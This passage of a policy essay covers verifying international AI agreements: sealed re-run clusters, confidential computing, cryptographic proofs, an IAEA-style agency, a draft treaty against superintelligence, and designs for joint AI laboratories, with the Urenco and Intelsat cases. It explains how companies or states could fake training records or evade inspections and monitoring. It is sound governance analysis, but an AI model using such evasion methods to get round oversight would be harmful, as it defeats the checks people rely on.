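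The sealed cluster recalculates the fingerprints to confirm that the company hasn't swapped any files, and searches the data for the banned papers. It then reruns each training segment from its start and compares the result with the next snapshot. The hardware introduces small random differences, so the results may not match exactly even if the company has been honest, and the two sides have to agree beforehand how large a difference to allow. If all 60 segments match and are free of banned papers, the cluster outputs "pass"; otherwise it outputs "fail". The operators then wipe its memory.

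If a fraction f of the segments is false, then

chance that n random checks find at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the segments are false, the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding a false one in 60 checks. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 45%, and the inspector would need about 300 checks to get back to 95%.

Sixty segments are 3% of the whole run. If the original training took 10,000 chips 90 days, a sealed cluster of 1,000 similar chips would take 27 days to re-run those segments. Saving ten times as many snapshots would make each segment a tenth as long and cut the re-run to under three days. But if each snapshot were a terabyte, the company would have to store 20,000 terabytes instead of 2,000.

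### How a company could fake the records

The company could cheat by falsifying far fewer than 5% of the segments. It could secretly train a model on the banned papers and insert it halfway through the records of a run that didn't use them. Only the segment containing the switch would be false, and 60 checks would have only a 3% chance of picking it. The sealed cluster would therefore need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

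The company could also submit code that only pretends to train and instead copies finished weights hidden in the data. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring the company to set the starting weights and the order of the data using random numbers it doesn't control. They could also test whether each snapshot has memorised some of the data it was just trained on, as a genuine snapshot should. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments. Randomising the order also doesn't work for some reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own data during training.

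Another problem would arise if a Chinese company had trained its model on Huawei chips. American inspectors might not trust Huawei chips in the sealed cluster, but the training might not run on anything else. The company could convert its code for American chips, but this would take work and might introduce new differences. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real one.

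### What a pass or fail can still reveal

Limiting the output of a check protects a model's weights because the weights are so large. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250 years to send out at 1,000 bits per second. A pass-or-fail result is a single bit.

Other secrets are much smaller than model weights. A 1,000-character description of a better training method is about 8,000 bits, which the same channel could carry in eight seconds. A 200-character phrase that gets around a model's safeguards would take less than two seconds. A slow channel therefore protects weights well but does little to protect algorithmic secrets and known weaknesses.

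Even pass-or-fail answers can leak information if the inspector chooses the questions. For example, a dishonest inspector could write a test that fails whenever the model has more than a certain number of parameters. Twenty such answers are enough to pick out one possibility in a million. The host can prevent this by reading the test program first, but a host that knows the questions can prepare a model to pass. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the questions stay secret but the host approves limits on what the program may do. The program might be allowed to put questions to the model, for instance, but not to read individual weights.

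Even with the sealed cluster, the fingerprints and the time the re-runs take would show the inspector roughly how long the training lasted and how much computing it used. Those facts would help a rival judge how far ahead or behind the company was.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing would let an inspector test a model without seeing it, and without showing the host the test questions. The host encrypts the model, the inspector encrypts the questions, and the chip decrypts both only for a program that both sides have approved. The chip then signs the result with a secret key to show which program produced it. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. The partners were not rivals, so the pilot is weak evidence that the method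 would satisfy governments that distrust each other.

The signature is worthless if someone extracts the key, because a forged result would then look genuine. Chip security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. In 2025 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found the previous year in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related hardware. A host that wanted to cheat would have far more money than a graduate student, and it could take its own chips apart in private.

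Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, and replacing 4 million of its H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues think an inspector could check for deliberate backdoors by taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and scanning them with an electron microscope. But the inspector would need the chip designs for comparison, and those are also valuable secrets.

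A separate guard processor beside each AI chip would avoid some of these problems, because its designers could focus only on security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one that encrypts the AI chip's data and destroys its own keys if anyone breaks in. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Some of the same technology appears in proposals to require every party's signed approval before a large training run can start. Used that way, a monitoring device would give each party a veto, which a rival could use to delay legitimate work during a crisis.

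### Cryptographic proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the host could show that a hidden model gave a particular answer, or that one step of training followed the agreed method, without revealing the model's weights. The host does the calculation and constructs a mathematical proof that it did so correctly. The inspector can check the proof on any computer, so would not need to trust the host's hardware.

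Constructing the proof takes much more computing than the calculation itself. If it takes 1,000 times as much, proving an answer that cost a tenth of a cent to produce would cost one dollar, and proving a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion. Proofs are therefore better suited to short tests than to whole training runs until they become much cheaper. They also cover only the calculations the host has chosen to prove, so they can't show that the host has no other model.

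### What an "IAEA for AI" could copy

Many people have proposed an "IAEA for AI" to carry out checks like these. Critics often call the idea unworkable because of broad differences between AI and nuclear technology, such as how a body could enforce its rules and what role governments play. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) sets that argument aside and compares 24 of the IAEA's tools individually with what AI inspectors would need.

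The IAEA's database of public information about nuclear activity would be the easiest of its tools to copy for AI. Twice a day, it collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software labels each item by country and facility, and analysts correct the labels. Independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's permission. It would expose no new secrets, but it would contain only what companies had announced or accidentally revealed.

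Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. Some countries tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about their trade in uranium ore concentrate. AI developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add incident reports or detailed results of attempts to break their safeguards. But developers can leave whatever they like out of voluntary reports.

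A compulsory inventory of the chips, memory and networking equipment in every data centre gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one, though it would provide the best evidence of the three. Krawec's more useful examples are therefore harder to introduce, which is a reason to start with the database but not to expect much from it alone. The IAEA gets more out of weak evidence by comparing its sources. An AI agency could do the same, for instance by asking why a company that had announced a data centre with 100,000 chips had declared only 60,000.

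### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Even a complete inventory of chips would prove less than an inventory of uranium. Stolen uranium leaves a shortfall in a plant's accounts, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors would also have to find out how each chip had been used, because the same chip can run a hospital's software and then train a banned model. Finding that out requires the methods that expose secrets.

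AI developers can also spread their work over many sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that current methods can find a large data centre, but it is unclear whether they would work on a site the size of a single rack. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training run, so they would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret buildings.

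Rules for AI also go out of date much faster than nuclear rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. Governments took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol after Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light in 1991. At the estimated rate, a limit on computing would have to fall about 700-fold in six years to keep blocking the same models.

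### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted a treaty that tries to deal with all three problems. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit many models had already passed by mid-2025, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

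The treaty would also ban research into better training methods. Without that ban, if better methods cut the calculations needed by a factor of three each year, a model that needs the full 10²⁴ calculations today would need only a ninth as many in two years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in less than three months.

A technical body would run the system under a council whose first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Before a run that needed approval, the developer would have to show the technical body all its code and training data. Staff would read them under supervision, and the system would log what they looked at. An American and a Chinese inspector would each have to be present and approve the run in writing, and neither could take away data or storage devices. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training. It would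 run its own tests and might give governments a summary of the results, but it would not share a model with a government that hadn't trained it unless the owner agreed. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners.

The United States and China would each also run a separate verification effort using their own intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to give both of them everything it received or produced. The IAEA, by contrast, gives its board mostly conclusions and keeps the details from member governments. Scher and colleagues think neither power would accept anyone else's judgment. UNSCOM's experience supports this view, since the NSA gave UNSCOM only partial transcripts and UNSCOM could not tell what had been left out.

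But the unfiltered rule is hard to reconcile with the draft's promise to protect commercial and state secrets. If the technical body holds an American company's training code, the rule seems to entitle China to it. The damage might be limited, because approved runs would be limited to methods from a published list and so should contain few new algorithmic secrets, but that restriction would not protect the training data.

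### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. They think a race to superintelligence would be worse, so their argument depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. They treat a 10% chance of human extinction as more than enough to justify the treaty. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% might reasonably refuse to show a rival any training data.

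The ban on research may be harder to enforce without leaks than the limits on computing. American and Chinese officials would interview each other's researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government in the room, and could place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. An interviewer checking whether a researcher has found a better training method would have to ask about the knowledge that companies most want to keep secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could misuse such methods, and that research on verification could also help people evade the restrictions.

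Other critics might fear that governments would use the treaty's powers, such as tracking chips and questioning scientists, against their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that the powers could be abused, but argue that a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would be a much greater threat to freedom. That comparison is fair only if the treaty would prevent such a superintelligence, and its rules for inspecting suspected secret sites have a serious weakness. A surprise inspection would need the agreement of the whole council, which would include the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies or act on its suspicions, and the draft allows countries to respond to credible evidence of a violation with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

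The draft also assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not seem able to help much in creating superintelligence, so controlling training was enough. Models have improved a lot since then. If a model can do useful AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask it as well as how companies train new ones, and those conversations could contain the secrets of every business and government office that uses it.

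## How would a joint AI laboratory protect its work?

Members of a joint laboratory would see far more of one another's secrets than a visiting inspector would. Unlike CERN, a "CERN for AI" would have model weights and training methods that it didn't want to publish. Most proposals partly address this risk by excluding rivals.

### Four proposals

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a mainly European laboratory that would work on making general-purpose AI trustworthy. It puts the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published at Oxford, proposes uniting "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing power but can't keep up with the United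 States or China alone.

The other two proposals would start with the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out a partnership between the American government, its allies and AI companies. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage imagines a civilian project that begins with a few companies and countries and might eventually include all the others.

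| | Petropoulos and colleagues | Abecassis and colleagues | Brundage | US-led partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Mid-sized AI countries, without the United States or China | United States and allies first, perhaps China later | United States, allies and companies |
| What members share | Ordinary research widely, sensitive research among full members | Findings and jointly developed industrial secrets | Security and safety work first, then computing power and training methods | Costs and use of the models |
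| What stays secret | Research with military uses, the most dangerous models | Members' existing intellectual property | Weights, and some training methods even from other staff | Weights and training methods |
| Who may enter | In-house teams only, for sensitive work | Staff of a few core facilities, with looser ties for research partners | Staff, and possibly outside safety researchers | People who pass American security checks |
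| Who holds the weights | The laboratory, which publishes or licenses the less dangerous ones | Founders would decide | Highly secure data centres | A cluster in the United States, perhaps also licensed bodies in member countries |

None of these proposals would make China a founding member. The paper on the US-led partnership says that admitting an adversary would create an unacceptable risk of espionage and theft. Brundage comes closest to including China. He thinks the project can't postpone the question for long, because China is strong in AI and the chip industry depends on Taiwan, but he has no detailed plan for admitting China.

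A partnership of allies could still reassure a rival such as China a little. Its members would have to tell one another when a large training run would start and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of this with China, along with redacted test results. But China would have only the word of America's allies, and would probably give it little weight.

### How security changes the laboratory

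Under the European proposal, the laboratory would become less open as its models improved. It would publish the weights of its early models. Once a model was too dangerous to publish, selected companies could license the weights. For the most dangerous models, the laboratory would keep the weights, and customers could only send questions to the model. Research would also have two security levels. Universities around Europe could join the lower level, while teams at the upper level would have very little contact with outsiders.

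The US-led partnership would be stricter from the beginning. American security agencies would protect its computers, buildings and staff, aiming for the top level on RAND's scale. At many government sites with such protection, people work in cramped rooms without windows, leave their phones outside and need permission to attend a conference abroad. Investigators ask about their money, drug use and sex lives. Some sites reject anyone with close relatives in a hostile country, so a laboratory with these rules could hardly employ a scientist sent by Beijing.

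Brundage argues that a project can keep its weights secret without being secretive about everything else. Outsiders could know who is allowed to change a model's behaviour, for example, and the staff could expose a false claim by their managers. Outside scientists could study the models over a restricted connection or on site. Such a project would be much more open than a weapons laboratory, but he also wants to divide training secrets among teams so that one leaker can't give away everything. He admits that this division might go too far if it stopped outsiders from trusting the project.

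Dividing up the secrets also conflicts with good research. Petropoulos and colleagues want "systems engineers" to move between programmes and connect their results, because separate teams tend to miss what others have learned. A spy in that job could gather secrets from several programmes.

### What happened at Urenco

Allies have run joint projects that held dangerous secrets. British and Canadian scientists contributed to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. Excluding allies would have kept Fuchs out, but Americans on the project also spied for the Soviet Union, so secrets would still have leaked.

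Urenco is a closer model for a laboratory that also has to do business. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set it up under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. The treaty required each government to protect centrifuge information under common classification and security rules. A joint committee of the three governments supervised these rules and could act only unanimously. The standards were the same on paper, but companies in three countries had to apply them.

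Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, gained access through one of those companies. In 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Although he had only a limited security clearance, he spent 16 days in 1974 at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and reported him. Khan's employer moved him to less sensitive work in 1975, and that December he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts.

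Pakistan used the designs to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons. Ruud Lubbers, who was Dutch economics minister in 1975, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. If so, officials deliberately took a risk that the treaty's rules could not have removed.

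A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs from Urenco, the uranium enrichment project run by Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, was possible partly because the partners had to exchange designs written in different languages. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, saw some of them when he was asked to translate them. A joint AI laboratory could translate with software, but it would still need contractors to run its buildings, repair its chips and label its data. The case also shows that the danger may come from a country outside the project. Khan took the designs to Pakistan, and there is no sign that any of the three partners needed to steal from the others.

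### Machines that customers can run but not open

Urenco's centrifuges later went to other countries as "black boxes", sealed machines that the buyer could run without learning how to build them. In 2006 the French company Areva bought half of the business that makes the centrifuges. Areva could install and run them at its own plant in southern France, but even as half-owner it did not get access to the secret design.

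An AI company does something similar when it lets customers send questions to a model that runs on the company's computers. This arrangement is less secure for AI, because a model's answers can help train another model, whereas someone with enriched uranium can learn little from it about how to build a centrifuge. An owner can also tell when someone has cut open a centrifuge, but can't always tell when someone has copied a model's weights.

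### Sharing the service but keeping the technology

Intelsat let its members share a service while most of the technology stayed with American firms. The United States and a group of allies founded it in 1964 to provide satellite communications worldwide. COMSAT, a private American company, managed the system and had just over 60% of the votes. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members had a right to all the inventions and technical data without paying extra. But their companies got work on the satellites only if they could compete on price and quality, and American firms had a large head start.

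American law and policy kept other technology out of reach. Export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes. The 1967 revision of *NSAM 338*, a White House directive from 1965, supported a single global satellite system but said that the United States "may decline to make available space technology". The US government was particularly careful with launchers, since a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead. Until 1983, every Intelsat satellite was launched from Florida.

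Even rivals could use Intelsat. By 1979 the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania had ground stations that worked with it, so they could send telephone calls through its satellites without learning how to build or launch one. But it was not always easy to give rivals access without helping their militaries. In 1972 the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to selling ground-station equipment to China because it would improve Chinese military communications.

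Intelsat's terms reflected the size of the American lead. European governments considered threatening to build their own system, but they didn't have the technology. Their position later improved, and agreements that took effect in 1973 limited the United States to 40% of the votes and ended COMSAT's control of the management. France also developed its own launcher so that it would not depend on the Americans. China, which can already build advanced AI, would have even less reason to accept a service that Washington could switch off. Abecassis and colleagues worry about this even for America's friends, because a foreign supplier could copy a country's data, hold back its best models or cut off access.

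### A laboratory that works only on safety

None of these projects admitted a rival as a full member, so designs for a laboratory that would are more speculative. The least risky design would be an institute that worked only on safety. American and Chinese scientists could study models whose weights are already public, test them for signs of deception and publish the methods that worked. The institute would have no private weights to steal and would not need a large training cluster.

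China or the United States could cheat by sending people to get their colleagues to reveal unpublished training methods. It might also keep its own best safety methods at home while learning everyone else's. These losses would usually be small, but some safety methods also make models more capable, and those would help a country that learned them even if it broke no rules.

The other members couldn't do much about a member that passed technology on without permission. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could suspend that member's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology and finally expel it. But expulsion would hardly matter to a government that could still read everything the laboratory published.

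The institute's work might also fall behind. Brundage notes that research into the inner workings of AI is mostly done either on public models, which lag a little behind the best ones, or inside the companies that own the best ones. Scientists who had only public models might miss a fault that appears first in a stronger model. Giving them access to the stronger model would expose the institute to the secrets it had avoided.

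### Separate compartments

A bigger laboratory could have a shared section for safety research and a closed section for each country's models. Petropoulos and colleagues compare their two security levels to a building where some partners stay in the lobby and only the most trusted have keys to the vault. In a laboratory shared by rivals, each country would have its own vault and no key to the other's.

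A made-up example shows what compartments can and can't do. Suppose a laboratory employs 3,000 people, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking its secrets in a given year. The chance that at least one person does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%.

Splitting the staff and secrets equally into ten compartments does not change that figure, but an ordinary leaker could take only a tenth of the secrets. Directors, security staff and people who repair the computers would still have access to more than one compartment.

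A member that cheated would get whatever was in the shared section and anything its staff could pick up from the other side. It could also attack the other member's vault from inside the site, which is easier than attacking from another continent. So two rivals might reasonably ask why their secret sections should be in the same building.

### A neutral site for sealed models

They could instead meet only for tests. Each side would bring a model on its own locked computer to a site in a third country. The visitors would question the model and see its answers but not its weights, much as Areva runs a centrifuge without opening it. The owner's engineers would stay with the computer and take it home afterwards.

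Before the tests, the two sides would agree on the number and type of questions. Suppose they allowed 20,000 answers averaging 500 tokens, or 10 million tokens in all. American agencies have accused Chinese companies of collecting billions of tokens for distillation, and 10 million is at most 1% of that. Such a limit would protect the model fairly well against copying, although a few answers could still reveal a weakness or a valuable trick.

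A cheating visitor might hide equipment in the building to pick up radio signals or changes in power use from the locked computer, or it might try to break in. The owner could lose the entire model in a successful break-in, so both sides would want to search the room, and the owner would probably bring its own shielding. The tests are also at risk because the locked computer could record every question for its owner to study. Confidential computing could hide the questions if both sides trusted a chip to do it.

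The owner could also cheat by bringing a more cautious model than the one it uses at home. Nothing would leak, but the visitors would learn nothing useful. They could take a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model and later compare it with the one running in the owner's data centres, but inspectors would need access to those data centres. Testing at a neutral site therefore can't replace inspections at home if the result must cover models in use.

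The choice of country would also matter, because the host government might spy for itself or under pressure from one side, and American export rules could delay the equipment. One advantage over a permanent laboratory is that the teams would have less time to learn from each other, because they would meet for days rather than years.

### Joint custody of the weights

If the two sides built a model together, neither would want the other to take it for itself. They could encrypt the weights and divide the key so that neither side could decrypt them alone.

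Suppose, for example, that the key is the digit 7. A computer picks a random digit, say 4, and gives it to the United States. It gives China 3, because 4 and 3 add up to 7. If the sum is more than 9, only the last digit counts. China can't learn anything about the key from its share, because the American digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and each possibility would give a different key. Real keys are far longer, but a thief who steals one share still learns nothing about the key.

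Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model's weights. China could join later. Half the computing would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut the data centres down. The main purpose of these arrangements is to stop the American government from seizing the model.

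The number of shares is a compromise between preventing theft and keeping the model usable. With nine shares and a threshold of six, a thief would need six, but any four members could block access by refusing to contribute theirs. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to block any major decision, yet six of the other eight founders could in principle combine their shares without it. If only the United States and China held shares, each could stop the other from using the model, and an accident that destroyed one share would make the weights useless to both.

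Divided keys protect stored weights much better than weights in use. To run the model, a chip has to decrypt the weights, or at least work with them in protected memory. If the host country controlled the building and could defeat that protection, it could copy the weights during an approved session. The other members' shutdown switches could then stop the joint data centre but not a copy running elsewhere. Forethought includes the divided weights only "if technically feasible".

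Joint custody would also not stop engineers who had built the model from remembering how to make another one. If one government expelled its partner and started again, it would lack the old weights but have many of the methods. The arrangement is better suited to storing a dangerous model that both sides want to study occasionally than to running a joint product every day.

### Would a joint laboratory reduce spying?

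A joint laboratory could give its members legal access to technology they would otherwise try to steal. Forethought suggests also offering benefits to countries outside the project that agree to stop training frontier models. These countries would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of its equity and the right to trade in AI products. Their governments would risk losing these benefits if they were caught stealing the model weights.

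Offering legal access to the laboratory's models should discourage theft most among countries that mainly want the economic benefits. A supply of reactor fuel would not have satisfied Pakistan in the 1970s, because it wanted weapons. A government that wanted a model for its armed forces might likewise prefer stolen weights, since a legal supplier could monitor its requests and cut off access during a war. Members of the laboratory could have similar motives. Brundage warns that a country with a secret AI project might use its votes to slow the joint project while it caught up.

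A joint laboratory could be a security risk because it would put the best models and methods in one place and give people from many countries a reason to be there. Forethought accepts that more participants could make security harder. But a single site could afford better protection than several competing companies could, and security agencies would have fewer places to defend.

Whether merging makes the companies' secrets safer depends on how much those secrets overlap. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of having all their secrets stolen in a given year, while a joint laboratory would have a 30% chance. If the companies all know much the same things, a thief needs to succeed only once. The chance of at least one theft from the five companies is 67%, so the joint laboratory is safer. If each company's secrets are completely different and equally valuable, a thief can expect to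 get 20% of the total from the separate companies and 30% from the laboratory, so merging increases the expected loss. Brundage thinks the companies' knowledge overlaps only partly, which puts the real case somewhere between these two.

The 30% figure also depends on who works at the laboratory. It might be reasonable for a well-guarded laboratory run by close allies. But if American and Chinese staff worked in the same teams, each government would have its own people inside from the first day and wouldn't need to recruit an insider like Fuchs or Khan.

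Brundage would reduce the risk by having members increase their contributions slowly. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, another might match it, and the first might then raise its contribution to 3%. He would also have members secure their chips and data centres before they pooled their training methods. This order makes sense for rivals as well as allies, because a member that becomes suspicious can take back its computing power but not a method it has already explained.
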